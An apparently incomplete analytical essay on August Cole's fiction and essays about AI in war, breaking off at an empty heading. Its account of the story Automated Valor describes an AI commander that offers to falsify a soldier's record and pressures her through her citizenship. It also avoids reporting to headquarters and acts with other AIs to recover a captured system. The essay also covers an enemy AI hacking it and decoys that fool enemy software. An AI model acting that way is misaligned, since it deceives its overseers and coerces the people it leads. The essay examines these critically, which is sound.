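# August Cole's short stories and essays on AI and war

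## Cole's stories and essays, and the rules of useful fiction

August Cole is an American writer of short stories and essays about future war, many of which involve AI. He was previously a journalist, first at MarketWatch and then at the Wall Street Journal, where he covered the defence industry. There he helped break stories about foreign spies hacking into the Joint Strike Fighter programme and about a shooting in Afghanistan involving the contractor Blackwater, according to the staff page of Useful Fiction, the company he now runs with P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. They started the company in 2021, according to *Telling Tales*, a magazine profile of it. From 2014 to 2017, Cole directed the Art of the Future Project at the Atlantic Council in Washington, which used stories and other creative work to gain insight into future conflicts. He is also an associate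 fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, where he focuses on AI and future warfare, according to the American news site Defense One.

Cole is known mainly for two novels he wrote with Singer. In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), China starts a third world war by attacking Hawaii, and American forces discover that the satellites and microchips they depend on have become weaknesses. Survivors on the islands start an insurgency. According to the CIA's *Review Ghost Fleet*, the US Navy falls back on a reserve of decrepit pre-digital warships, with help from Silicon Valley and an adventurous billionaire. *Burn-In* (2020) is set in a near-future Washington where robots and AI have spread through ordinary work. An FBI agent has to field-test a robot partner while they hunt a terrorist who turns the city's automated systems into weapons.

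### What useful fiction is

In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, a 2020 article for the Canadian military, Cole and Singer define useful fiction as a hybrid of narrative and research analysis, meant to entertain and educate. They also call it FICINT, or "fictional intelligence", after the abbreviations that spies use for human sources (HUMINT) and intercepted signals (SIGINT). Air University's *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* credits the pair with coining FICINT. They concede that the practice is older than the word, since NATO soldiers of the Cold War read Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War* and Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, novels about the battles they expected to fight.

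Cole and Singer distinguish useful fiction from science fiction by its intent and discipline. Jules Verne influenced thinking about submarine warfare without setting out to, whereas a writer of useful fiction starts from research that somebody in government ought to absorb and builds a plot to convey it. Cole and Singer compare this to parents hiding spinach in a fruit smoothie. The writer therefore has to know the subject first. As a cautionary example, they cite the Hollywood writers whom the CIA consulted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, who knew nothing about al-Qaeda and came up with film plots.

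Useful fiction is harder to distinguish from forecasting. A forecaster commits to an event and a date, ideally with a probability, and can turn out to be wrong. Singer, speaking when Defense One (2026) launched the pair's column, called their stories "not predictions, but tools" for thinking. In 2020 the two had allowed that a story could sometimes be an act of prediction, and that its value might lie in preventing the outcome it imagined. That makes the method very hard to score, since a story is vindicated if the event happens and may be vindicated even if it doesn't. Readers have treated the novels as forecasts anyway. The editors who interviewed Singer and Cole (2025) for *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* invited them back expressly to reflect on their predictions.

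Wargames are the closest method to useful fiction, but Cole and Singer complain that many include equipment nobody has begun to build or extend into the 2080s. A more basic difference is that players in a wargame make choices its designer did not foresee, and the side that paid for the game can lose. A story can show a reader what a situation might feel like from inside a vehicle or a headquarters, which a game seldom does, but its author controls the enemy, so no opponent is really trying to win.

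### The rules

Cole and Singer set themselves several constraints, which they call "the rules of the real". The action takes place on Earth, preferably somewhere readers will recognise, such as a bar in Hawaii or Union Station in Washington. The characters are people who might plausibly be there, and they behave as such people would. Confusion and small failures must spoil every plan. Cole and Singer call these "fog" and "friction", terms they borrow from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. They rule out stories in which everything works and the good side wins. Their model is *The War That Never Was?*, a 2020 story by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, and Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA. In it, China gets its way over Taiwan almost without fighting because the United States had prepared for a different contest.

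The most important rule for stories about AI is the ban on "vaporware", which means that every technology in the text must already exist or be in development. Characters can exploit only software flaws that researchers have already exposed and fire only weapons that already exist. A related rule limits how far in the future a story can be set. Paraphrasing Arthur C. Clarke, Cole and Singer argue that beyond a generation or two, the forces of change go in so many directions that the writer has moved from science into magic.

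Next, they ask writers to do the same research that a nonfiction book would need, including archival work and expert interviews, and to show it by citing sources. They tested this idea in *Ghost Fleet*, which they began in 2013, when most of the security debate was still about terrorism. They gave the book endnotes so that readers could check whether a given danger was real.

The remaining advice is about craft, mainly how to get the reader to the end. Someone once came to Cole and P.W. Singer wanting to write a *Ghost Fleet* for American health policy but could not say who the characters were, and the project went no further. Cole and Singer also recommend a worthy adversary, and a varied cast partly to guard against the blind spots of a single point of view.

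*Burn-In* offers an example of friction. Its FBI agent wears augmented-reality glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras all over the city, and each piece of that equipment has a real counterpart. The agent's data network connects poorly with the older gear the Washington police carry, because the FBI and the police have different budgets and buy their equipment through different systems. A careless writer would have let the agent see everything. In the novel's words, "Whatever the speed of Moore's Law" (the steady growth in computing power), "government bureaucracy will survive it". The detail takes little away from the plot, and it directs attention to procurement, which determines what a soldier or a police officer can do with AI at least as often as the algorithm does.

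The rules are weak in allowing technology that is still "in development". Armed forces have many programmes in development that will arrive late or never. A writer who draws on them adopts the optimism of the people who run them, and an endnote can show that a programme exists without showing that it will work. The ban on vaporware also doesn't cover combinations of technologies. A story may cite a source for each of ten machines without any evidence that all ten will work together on the same night.

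### The short work

Cole's solo stories are mostly about soldiers in Europe. *ANTFARM* appeared in 2015 in *War Stories from the Future*, an Atlantic Council anthology that he edited. *Discards*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute on 10 August 2016, is about what becomes of battlefield technology and people after a conflict. The institute published *Underbelly* on 11 January 2017 and describes it as a story of war in Europe after a change to Article V, the NATO treaty clause that commits members to defend one another. *Automated Valor*, about the young driver of an infantry fighting vehicle, came out in May 2018 in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. *Known Enemies* was part of Cole's contribution to a NATO study of operations in 2040. NOSI, a site that indexes military fiction, also lists *Omega* and *Angry Trident*, both written for the Atlantic Council, and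 *Arctic Night*, written for the Norwegian Army. Russia is the opponent in these three and in *Underbelly*.

Military organisations sponsored some of the stories Cole wrote alone, so he did not choose their subjects freely. The British Army commissioned *Automated Valor* to explore land warfare twenty years ahead, and NATO's Innovation Hub backed *Known Enemies*. With Singer, the commissions grew into something like a teaching business. In the late summer of 2022 the two ran a writing workshop for 40 soldiers at the Joint Special Operations University in Tampa, Florida. Engberg-Pedersen (2026) describes the workshop in *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* ("A tool in the service of security"), a Danish newspaper essay. Participants were asked to imagine political and military threats and turn them into short stories, the best of which were to appear with Cole and Singer's own in an anthology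 for American special operations forces. Engberg-Pedersen is struck by how similar the futures in this new military fiction are. The rules probably explain some of the similarity, because writers who may use only what is in development will draw on the same programmes, but the customers may explain more of it.

The pair published other stories directly in the press. One, written for Defense Scoop in September 2022, is about an attack by unmanned systems so common that nobody can say who sent them (Atlantic Council, *Cole in Defense Scoop on the possible future impact of unmanned technologies*, 2022).

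Cole has written fewer essays than stories, and in the essays he argues openly for policies. Defense One's *Author Archive* for Cole lists five, two of which he wrote alone. In one of these he asks how people should treat military robots that seem increasingly human, and in the other he urges the Pentagon not to lose what he calls the innovation arms race. He wrote two others with Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition. In one of those, they argue that the Pentagon's most essential suppliers will be the firms that master robotics and AI. The archive lists SparkCognition as Cole's affiliation, and by 2020 he was a consultant there. He disclosed the connection, but it is still relevant when he argues for buying more AI.

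### "Fictional Intelligence", the 2026 column

Defense One announced the column on 6 February 2026 as a monthly series of short, scenario-driven stories by Singer and Cole. By late November, Defense One's *Author Archive* for Singer showed only six joint stories, with none between March and August. The first was a reprint, and military organisations had sponsored at least four of the six.

That first story, *Mission ahead, heavens above* (Defense One, 2026), came from the anthology that the Joint Special Operations University had produced with the two authors. Singer's list *Useful Fiction* dates it 9 February. American commandos seize a Chinese satellite ground station in Argentina while other teams strike launch sites and stations around the world. AI appears throughout in a supporting role, with software picking firing positions for the Rangers and finding a sniper's hiding place. The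 story is mainly about how space power depends on buildings and cables on the ground.

One short passage goes further. The AI system has approved a strike by small explosive drones on some mortar crews, and the task force commander, Colonel Shieh, wants to see for himself that no civilians are nearby. He is wary because an enemy had earlier tampered with the image-recognition software of another American unit, which then hit an empty civilian bus that the software had labelled a Chinese combat robot. By the time Shieh calls up the camera footage, the mortar pits have vanished from his display. His check comes too late to stop anything, and while making it he loses track of a second team that has run into trouble. Singer and Cole do not dwell on this, though it is a sharper observation about human approval than anything the characters say aloud. Little else goes wrong. The second team's setback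 lasts a few paragraphs, and many new machines work as their makers hoped, on several continents at once.

Two stories written for NATO bodies followed in March. Defense One's *The quantum curtain* (2026) takes the form of a memo to the American president, dated January 2033, after a privacy-minded billionaire has given the public unbreakable encryption by satellite. AI is practically absent, apart from a passing reference to a Chinese proposal to ban autonomous undersea weapons. AI is central to Defense One's *Going hunting* (2026), in which a NATO task force must use a swarm of underwater drones to find smart mines in the Black Sea. Both stories open with a note that they blend fiction with research, but neither closes with endnotes, so the authors apply their own rule about showing the work less strictly in the column than in the book. This makes it harder for readers to tell which of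 the machines exist.

Defense One's *Shock wave* (2026), the August column, is another invented memo, this time by a Chinese colonel surprised by an American lead in hypersonic missiles. The premise is entirely about missiles and doesn't involve AI. A US Air Force research body sponsored the story, and its purpose was plain. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *CASI's "SHOCK WAVE*, the page that introduces the story, calls the scenario "100% out of line with reality today" and continues, "If we want this future, we need to act now." Cole and Singer's method allows "what if" stories that depart from current trends, but this one fits poorly with their warning against plots where everything goes to plan. The sponsor's favoured investment succeeds and the enemy is left aghast, which makes the story more like a request for funding than a test of whether the funding is justified.

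Singer and Cole published two more stories that autumn. *Cold comfort* (Singer and Cole, 2026), published on 12 September, begins with a Polish naval commando walking into a bar, and Defense One's one-line description of the story does not mention AI. *Across the line* (Singer and Cole, 2026), published on 31 October, is about how the US Army's infantry, armour and robotic systems might fight together. It centres on the human-machine team, a unit whose people and AI-run systems depend on each other.

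## Soldiers commanded by machines and fighting beside them

Eight years before *Across the line*, Cole imagined a human-machine team with the machine in charge. *Automated Valor*, a story he wrote for the British Army and published with the U.S. Naval Institute, is set in Djibouti in April 2039. A Shanghai company has closed the port it runs there in a financial dispute, Chinese troops hold the surrounding district, and a mostly British coalition has come to reopen the port.

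Three soldiers commanded by Churchill operate a six-ton armoured vehicle called a Marathon. They belong to the British Commonwealth Legion, which recruits foreigners on three-year contracts that count towards British citizenship. Sticky, a 24-year-old private from Taiwan, is the gunner. C, from Krakow, is the driver and mechanic, and JoJo, a Venezuelan staff sergeant, keeps the vehicle's systems working together.

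For several pages, Cole gives few signs that Churchill is software. It gives orders in a steady voice, cuts JoJo off when he grumbles and sighs before a fight. Then a rocket damages the vehicle, the voice breaks up into a jumble of ages and sexes, and Cole explains that Churchill is an "Active Combat Entity", an AI commander that speaks to each soldier in whichever voice makes that soldier perform best. Sticky hears Winston Churchill's American mother, JoJo hears the ambitious young Winston of the Boer War, and C hears the wartime prime minister. The delay is clever because it leads readers to take Churchill for an officer, as the crew do.

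### What Churchill decides and what the crew decide

Churchill makes most of the important decisions without asking anyone in the vehicle. It picks the underground garage where they hide and refuses to radio the nearby tanks for help. When JoJo asks how much time they have left, it tells him he needs stimulants, and it tells C that it is raising his dose too. When JoJo later tries to send tasks to the rest of the force, Churchill keeps throwing him out of the system and says so. It also passes on an order that reroutes the Marathon mid-mission. The order may have come from a human headquarters, but the crew hear it only from Churchill and don't ask who gave it.

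Responsibility for the killing is harder to assign. Sticky fires many of the weapons, but sometimes her glove tickles to prompt her, and sometimes Churchill has already lined up the targets. She also releases forty "roaches", eight-legged explosive crawlers that find enemy infantry by the carbon dioxide the soldiers exhale. Nobody approves a roach's individual attacks, so it is an autonomous weapon. About 270 civilians, who also exhale carbon dioxide, live in the tower above the garage. JoJo reports that none of them is within ten metres of the expected centre of the fight, but no one asks how a roach would tell a resident on the stairs from a Chinese soldier.

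Cole spells out a requirement for human approval only once. The Marathon is two vehicles joined in the middle. The front half holds the crew, and the rear half holds the laser turret, most of the small robots and Churchill. If the halves separate, Churchill fights the rear one with full autonomy, so a person has to agree first. Churchill announces the split without waiting for the crew's opinion, then sends them a simulation of the next ten minutes and asks them to review it carefully. A few explosions go off, JoJo notices that he is soaked in sweat, and Churchill asks, "Concur?" JoJo confirms by voice. After the split, Sticky asks C whether he even looked at the plan.

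JoJo's consent meets the formal requirement but gives him little control. He understands what the vehicle is about to do, but not why they are in the garage. He could say no, but Churchill has chosen the place and the moment and offered only one plan, and refusing would leave three people in a damaged vehicle in an underground garage with one exit. After the fight, Churchill explains that it knew the Chinese unit's AI would follow them underground and wanted it to. "We were the bait," JoJo says. Nobody had asked them about the decision that put their lives at risk, which came well before the one they approved.

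A human officer might have done the same, since commanders do use units as bait and don't ask soldiers to approve orders under fire. But JoJo could question a human officer afterwards and judge the answer by what he knew of the person. With Churchill, he can't tell whether the trap was planned or was a blunder that Churchill later presented as a plan. Only minutes earlier, C had concluded that hiding in the garage was a mistake.

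Churchill also has leverage over Sticky, who is not yet a citizen. Before the fighting starts, it tells the crew that she nearly has enough points for citizenship and adds, "Maybe I can fudge it." Later it mentions that she won't become a citizen if a hired gunship accidentally hits a wedding. When JoJo works out that they were bait, Sticky keeps quiet because, Cole writes, she has taken Churchill's hint about her membership. JoJo, who talks back more than she does, has been a citizen for nearly five years. With her citizenship at stake, any approval Sticky gave would mean little. The offer to fudge is also worrying because an AI commander that will falsify a record to help a soldier it favours may falsify others.

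### The attack on Churchill

The crew take over from Churchill twice. The first time, after the rocket hits, Churchill hands the driving to C and reduces its own use of the vehicle's failing power. JoJo shuts down every outside connection, then finds that Churchill's processing load jumped 87 seconds earlier and that a network port is open when none should be.

A Chinese AI, which Cole calls a "cracker", has reached Churchill. A technical sergeant in the enemy infantry carries it on her back. The cracker only has to make Churchill doubt its own ability to carry out the mission, not win it over, so that Churchill can no longer manage the people in the vehicle efficiently. Defense One has since published an article by Tye Graham and Singer about Chinese preparations for similar battles, in which AI systems distort one another's reality.

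JoJo asks Churchill whether it is fit to fight and gets no reply. He takes off a glove and touches the other two crew members with his bare hand, covers a camera with his boot and draws a finger across his throat, the sign they had agreed on for a compromised commander. They get ready to destroy the vehicle and hide, although they have never heard of anyone surviving that. This is the sharpest scene in the story because the safeguard that works is one Churchill can't see or hear. Almost everything else the crew know reaches them through screens, earpieces and suits that Churchill also uses.

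Then Churchill comes back, as calm as ever. JoJo demands that it verify its authority, and all three soldiers sigh with relief when it passes a series of spoken codes and signals to their suits. The codes may show that nobody has replaced or badly damaged Churchill, but they can't show that what it learned from the enemy is true. Churchill announces at once that the objective has changed because of its "conversation" with the Chinese AI, and says it would rather not contact headquarters. JoJo goes along with this, though most sergeants would worry about an officer who returned from an unsupervised talk with the enemy with a new mission and wanted to keep quiet about it.

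The new objective is another Churchill. Chinese forces have taken the combat system out of a different Marathon, and it is still conscious and resisting. C objects that this should never happen, because the cardinal rule is that the "machine dies first". The rule appears to mean that a crew must destroy its AI before the enemy can capture it. Churchill agrees with the rule but still drives three people towards the port to reach the captured system. C asks whether they are going to recover it or erase it, and nobody tells him.

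There's an obvious military reason to go, since a captured Churchill could teach China how the others think. But Churchill says its human superiors know about the capture and haven't decided what to do. It heard the news "among the others", which seems to mean other AI commanders, and no human in the story orders the mission. The rule treats the machine as expendable, but by the last page soldiers are risking their lives for one, apparently on the initiative of another. When Churchill says "We take care of our own," it is no longer clear whom "our own" includes.

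### Three objections from 2019

In March 2019 the U.S. Naval Institute published a critique of the story written as an after-action review, the U.S. Army's method of drawing lessons from an operation. The reviewer disclosed having co-edited *Strategy Strikes Back*, a book about Star Wars and modern war to which Cole contributed a chapter. The review is friendly, but the reviewer found three things in the story hard to believe.

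The reviewer expected automation in the air and at sea, where there is less clutter, but struggled to imagine it changing ground combat so much within a single generation, before adding, "But maybe." By 2026 that change looks more plausible. The US Army wants robots rather than soldiers to make first contact with an enemy, and The Washington Times (2026) lists three divisions and an engineer brigade that are testing the idea. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that the army tried out robots at Fort Knox that can hunt for targets and coordinate attacks. Ukraine is building at least 50,000 ground combat drones this year, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2026). The reviewer also thought realistic humanoid robots were not yet on the horizon. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, now wants humanoid-like machines in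 battle within six months and an assault without infantry within a year, according to *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026).

Most of these machines are still far less autonomous than Churchill. Operators steer the Ukrainian ground vehicles by live video, and a jammed vehicle falls back on preprogrammed instructions. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of that war, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies dependence on a continuous link to a human operator as a common weakness of today's unmanned systems. Such a machine would be close to useless in Cole's garage, where the radios are off.

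Cole's British tank platoons, in which two soldiers crew one tank and three others drive themselves, are also more advanced than anything in these reports. The U.S. Army's *The 10x Tank Platoon* gives a reason to be careful with such forecasts. More than 25 years ago, army planners began work on a force whose robotic sensors were supposed to give it nearly complete awareness of the battlefield, and most of the people developing combat concepts laughed at the idea. The reviewer underestimated how quickly robots would reach the ground war, but was more accurate about how much they would do there by themselves.

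The reviewer objects mainly to an AI as leader, arguing that soldiers follow leaders for their presence and charisma, and often because they would like to become like them. The reviewer uses the myth scholar Joseph Campbell's definition of a hero as someone who gives his or her life to something larger. By that definition, an AI can't be a hero because it has no life to lose, so soldiers may not follow it. The reviewer concedes that they might if better judgement were all that mattered.

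Cole had anticipated some of this. Churchill has just driven its half of the vehicle into the open under fire when C teases it about being immortal, and it replies that it isn't. Still, JoJo has a button that ejects a drive holding copies of Churchill from the past 72 hours, and there are no copies of JoJo. Cole has a better reply to the claim that the bond has to be human, because in the story the Ministry of Defence has manufactured a bond that works, with a separate voice for each listener. This weakens the reviewer's objection as a prediction, though not as a moral complaint. The crew also have plainer reasons to obey, including citizenship and having nowhere else to go, and they have kept a secret signal in case they stop trusting their commander.

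Real armies offer little evidence either way, because the systems they describe advise or assist. In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), the chief expects the advantage to go to the system that understands its data better and "proposes solutions". The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles, but it does not put a vehicle in command. Officers are debating the matter nonetheless. The winter issue of Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026) includes one article on AI and mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them work out how to achieve it, and another on humans in the kill chain. The line between adviser and commander may matter less than it appears to, since Churchill also proposes a solution before the split, and JoJo has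 a few seconds to agree.

The reviewer's last objection is that war is an attempt to impose a new social reality, and a population would be much less likely to accept one dictated by a computer program. The strategist Thomas Barnett makes a similar point, asking to be woken up when drones can organise local elections in Afghanistan. *Automated Valor* barely tests this objection, because Churchill is trying to get through Djibouti and has no plan to govern it. The residents appear mainly as an obstacle. JoJo clears onlookers off a roof with a fake warning of a Chinese drone strike, and the coalition feeds false images to people wearing augmented-reality equipment. The reviewer's view gets some support from the locals who are raising money for ammunition to keep every army off their block.

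Events in Ukraine also don't settle whether a town would let software run it. DroneXL (2026) discusses an essay by a retired four-star general named Mingus about soldiers who surrendered to robots during an operation by Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. These surrenders are weak evidence because a soldier who gives up to a machine is trying to stay alive, and people control the machine.

Elsewhere in Cole's world, though, millions of people accept a system partly run by software. A group of AI systems in three British ministries, nicknamed the "royal family", manages the secret criteria for granting citizenship, which people around the world compete for. Those who join do so voluntarily and receive health care, education and access to markets in return. The reviewer liked this scheme as an answer to the shrinking populations of America's allies and urged the United States to consider something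 similar, but didn't mention the AI systems' role in choosing applicants.

### Attachment to machines

A year before the story appeared, Cole wrote about feelings towards robots in *How Should We Treat Our Military Robots?* (Defense One, 2017). He describes investors and engineers watching a video in which an engineer uses a hockey stick to push a box away from Atlas, a humanoid robot that is trying to pick it up. The audience laughs, and then the laughter starts to sound uneasy. Cole wonders what the defence world is missing if these people don't know how to respond.

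Much of the essay is about control. Neural networks can't explain their decisions to the people who built them. The American military insists on keeping a human in or on the decision-making "loop", while companies go beyond that limit. Cole asks whether it is too soon to think about "Computational Laws of Armed Conflict". He returns to emotion only at the end, where he links it to a warning by H. R. McMaster, then the national security adviser. McMaster warned that people cling to mistaken beliefs about technology because those beliefs describe war as they would like it to be. Cole thinks human-like machines could reinforce such beliefs unless people are honest about how the machines make them feel. The idea is useful, but one uneasy audience is slim evidence for it, and Cole never answers the question in his title.

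In *Automated Valor*, the crews' attachment to their machine commanders is deliberate, and they benefit from it. They enjoy their own Churchill's quirks, feel that it belongs to them and argue about which voice it uses when it talks to itself. But when Churchill returns from its encounter with the cracker, the crew feel relieved just when suspicion would have been more useful. *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?*, a Small Wars Journal essay named after a Star Wars droid, discusses how soldiers might honour such machines or sacrifice themselves for them. The droids it imagines have sufficiently human bodies as well as personalities, whereas Cole's crew get attached to a commander whose only body is half a vehicle.

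Cole's earlier story *Discards* extends the question of obligation to the time after the fighting ends, and its title could refer to the machines or the people.

*Burn-In* reverses the relationship in *Automated Valor*. The FBI agent is testing her robot partner and can judge it inadequate. In the Marathon, Churchill adjusts the soldiers' drugs and offers the possibility of altering one soldier's record. A bond can form in either arrangement, but it is easier to think clearly about a machine that is still being tested than about one that may decide where you can live.

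### People and machines in the 2026 stories

By 2026 the machines in Cole and Singer's fiction had moved down the chain of command. *Across the line* treats robots as another combat arm that has to cooperate with the infantry and armour. *Automated Valor* is critical of such cooperation, and JoJo complains that the heavy tanks are hours or days away and get in the way when they arrive.

*Going hunting*, also in Defense One, shows the new division of labour. Commander Heidi Bonner of the Royal Navy has to find out what is blowing up grain ships in the Black Sea. Her task force combines satellite images, sonar and sound recordings from fishing boats, but neither the officers nor their AI analysis systems can find a pattern. On a walk, she sees two fishermen casting lures for mackerel and gets the idea of using bait. Within a day, dozens of underwater drones are playing the recorded sound of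 a damaged freighter and listening for a response. A Russian robotic mine, which has been waiting for the right ship and can't distinguish the recording from a real one, rises from the seabed.

Both plots depend on bait. In the 2018 story an AI commander uses three people as bait without telling them, while in the 2026 story a person uses machines. The swarm mostly runs itself because communication underwater is so poor, but it only searches, lures and identifies. Bonner decides what to do about the mines, and even she has to propose the depth charges to her superiors. This difference doesn't prove that Cole has changed his mind about AI commanders, because he wrote the later story with Singer for a NATO research centre, and it concerns a nearer future and a part of the battlefield where the 2019 reviewer already expected automation to come more easily.

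The arrangement is also comfortable for the humans. Bonner's best idea comes from instinct, and she decides how to respond to the mine in less than a second, with her eyes closed. Before that, she and her deputy study the mine closely enough to notice the growth on its hull, but they are looking at a picture that software has assembled from the swarm's sensors, filling in the target as it goes. JoJo relied on Churchill's simulation in much the same way, and nobody in *Going hunting* asks what would happen if the picture were wrong.

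## The case for putting AI into military units quickly

Bonner's plan works because a machine mistakes a recording for a ship. Cole had based a policy proposal on the same weakness five years earlier. In *Left of Beep*, Cole (2021) urged the Pentagon to create an "Algorithmic Warfare Group", whose members would live with front-line units and help them fool the enemy's AI. The article, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, opens with a page of fiction.

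In one story, an American scout platoon in Lithuania has glued purple foam mushrooms to its Stryker wheeled armoured vehicles and mounted a giant cloth ladybug on a turret. Russian drones are searching for artillery targets, and the platoon has to run from a barrage about once a day. The soldiers feel ridiculous, but the odd shapes should make the drones' software classify the vehicles as civilian vans. The platoon's adviser is Willie, a 28-year-old with a doctorate in data science from MIT. Computers at Fort Meade, in Maryland, generated the ladybug design only 24 hours ago, and dozens of advisers across Europe have been building copies by hand.

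### The argument of "Left of Beep"

Cole assumes that AI will change war within the decade. He expects it to speed up commanders' decisions, put robots at the centre of the fighting, and save money and lives in duller work such as aircraft maintenance. He thinks that how quickly and how well each side adopts AI will heavily influence who wins, and may decide the outcome. He cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which found the United States unprepared and wanted the Pentagon to be "AI ready" by 2025. His author note says he had written fiction commissioned by that body. He also points to the importance of AI at companies such as Google and Tesla, but the comparison is weak because an enemy will work full-time to make military software fail, which is the subject of the rest of the article.

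Cole also argues that the winners will be those who develop AI from the bottom up, designing and testing it constantly with the people who use it. He thinks the Pentagon already accepts this but underrates the risk that the knowledge won't reach front-line troops in time to change how they fight. The whole proposal depends on that risk being real, which Cole mostly asserts rather than supports.

Cole's model is the Asymmetric Warfare Group, which the army set up at Fort Meade in 2006. Its advisers worked with units in Iraq and Afghanistan to avoid "tactical surprise" and counter improvised bombs, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to discontinue AWG, REF efforts next year*. The group's motto was "left of boom", which refers to the part of a timeline before a bomb explodes, when somebody can still find it or its maker. Cole replaces the boom with a beep, presumably the signal that a machine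 has found its target, so a unit that acts left of the beep beats the machine before being detected.

The new group would begin with about two dozen advisers and researchers. Some would join special forces teams in the Baltics, the Arctic and the Pacific near China, mostly to observe, and would then pass on what they learned to ordinary infantry. They would study the known failures of commercial AI, such as driverless cars that don't see emergency vehicles, and look for ways to cause similar failures in enemy sensors. They would also help settle, before a war starts, what data armies, allies and companies may share. In Cole's example, a Lithuanian intelligence unit that had captured a Russian drone could tell Willie which of his shapes would work.

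Cole would place the group under the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which would protect it from the rest of the bureaucracy. He also wants its advisers to have direct access to senior commanders, since they will make enemies if they keep finding units unprepared.

In the U.S. Army's *Army to discontinue Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force*, officials explained that they were closing the original group because the army was turning to "great power competition" and the group's people and money would be more useful in fighting units. They set a deadline of 30 September 2021, ten weeks before Cole's article appeared. Cole wants the group back for the same kind of war that the army gave as its reason for closing it. He admits that the idea may look absurd, but he doesn't answer the army's point, which is partly about numbers, since two dozen Willies would make little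 difference in a war with Russia.

The opening scene adds to the argument by showing why an adviser has to be there in person. A design that leaves Maryland in the morning is no use until somebody glues it to a turret. The scene also introduces the issue of trust. The lieutenant says he trusts Willie "plenty", but not the AI systems behind him, which supports Cole's later claim that the group would depend on its people more than its code.

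The scene is less reassuring about testing. Nobody in the platoon knows whether the ladybug works. The lieutenant says they will find out if the Russians wipe out the company, and Willie answers, "That's data too." The joke describes the method accurately, because the platoon is being used to test the ladybug. Cole returns to the line at the end of the article and treats it as wisdom.

### The essays with Amir Husain

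Cole's two earlier essays with Husain are far more ambitious. They wrote *Putin Says Russia’s New Weapons Can’t Be Beat* (2018) for Defense One after a speech in which Vladimir Putin showed an animation of warheads heading for Florida. Cole and Husain oppose relying on more conventional missile defences, which are hard to build, cause political trouble in the countries that host them and support Putin's story of an encircled Russia. In their alternative ending to the animation, thirteen unmanned submarines surface off the coast and launch hundreds of electric quadcopters, which form swarms, sort themselves into layers by the explosives they carry and climb to meet the warheads.

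The warheads in this scene travel at Mach 20, or roughly six kilometres a second. A quadcopter could hit one only if it were already almost exactly in its path. Cole and Husain consider power management and the cost of a global sensor network surmountable, and conclude that the biggest obstacle is finding the will to break with convention. As evidence that the idea is not hypothetical, they report that SparkCognition had worked on it for a few years and filed patents. The idea would therefore be allowed even under the ban on vaporware, although a patent application only describes a design and doesn't show that a small drone can stop a nuclear warhead.

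In *A New Industrial Base Is Taking Shape. Call It the Military-AI Complex* (Defense One, 2019), Cole and Husain call a revolution in war driven by AI and robotics "a near-term certainty". They want the Pentagon and its suppliers to learn from the big technology companies. Their best example is Amazon, which reportedly had more than 100,000 robots at work by 2017. They argue that a country that automates its supply and maintenance will gain a decisive edge, and an army can check that claim in peacetime more easily than any claim about swarms. They also cite Netflix's 23 Emmys, which are less clearly relevant to an army. The title plays on "military-industrial complex", the phrase Dwight Eisenhower used to warn about the influence of arms makers, though Cole and Husain are recommending a new set of them.

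Husain ran SparkCognition (now Avathon) from its founding in 2013 until the end of 2023, according to the Milken Institute's *Amir Husain*. He also founded SparkCognition Government Systems, a government business chaired by Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, according to UT Austin's *Amir Husain*. Cole worked for SparkCognition on "creative foresight", according to Defense One's *August Cole*. So the swarms that the two men proposed as an answer to Russian missiles were something Husain's company hoped to own. In 2019 they named "the authors' SparkCognition" among the firms that might become fixtures of the new industry.

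The connection matters most where readers have to take their word for something, especially the claim that the technical problems are solvable, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes a wider pattern of industry leaders helping to shape policy on the testing and oversight of technology they have a financial stake in. Cole's author note in "Left of Beep" mentions consulting for "an AI company" without naming it. The conflict is milder there because the plan mainly calls for hiring people.

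One forecast in the 2019 essay has held up well. Cole and Husain expected even small organisations to be able to make their own software as machines learned to write code. Users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, have built 100,000 custom AI agents with tools that need little or no programming, according to an article from the think tank CNAS (2026). Its author was director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, one of the platform's suppliers, so this praise too comes from someone with an interest in the platform.

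### Ethics as a military advantage

From 2020 to 2023 Cole was also part of *Warring with Machines*, a project with very different sponsors. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) ran it with money from the Research Council of Norway, and Cole led the team on AI and strategy. The project's researchers studied the people who serve alongside AI-enabled machines. They drew on virtue ethics, which concerns the qualities a person needs to act well, and they wanted to keep clear who is responsible when a machine takes over a human task.

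Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, discuss the technical and ethical problems of AI in each phase of an operation, from gathering data through command to the use of weapons. They argue that using AI ethically brings military advantage through alliances, sustainable use and better relations with private companies. Cole had made a similar argument earlier in "Left of Beep", where he suggested that American military standards for data could set an example for business. Fisher (2021), a research assistant on the project, welcomed the suggestion in a response titled *Giant Fake Ladybugs on Tanks?* and stressed that biased data produces biased systems, with consequences for women and racial minorities.

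Appealing to military advantage is likely to persuade officers, but it's least useful when the careless option would win. Willie's decoys, for example, make an armoured vehicle look like a civilian van to Russian software. The laws of war forbid killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Hiding from a drone may not break that rule, but opening fire from the disguised vehicle might. A Russian programmer who discovered the trick would also have a reason to make the drones attack vans. Cole doesn't raise any of this, although PRIO lists his article among its publications.

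### The warning from 2025

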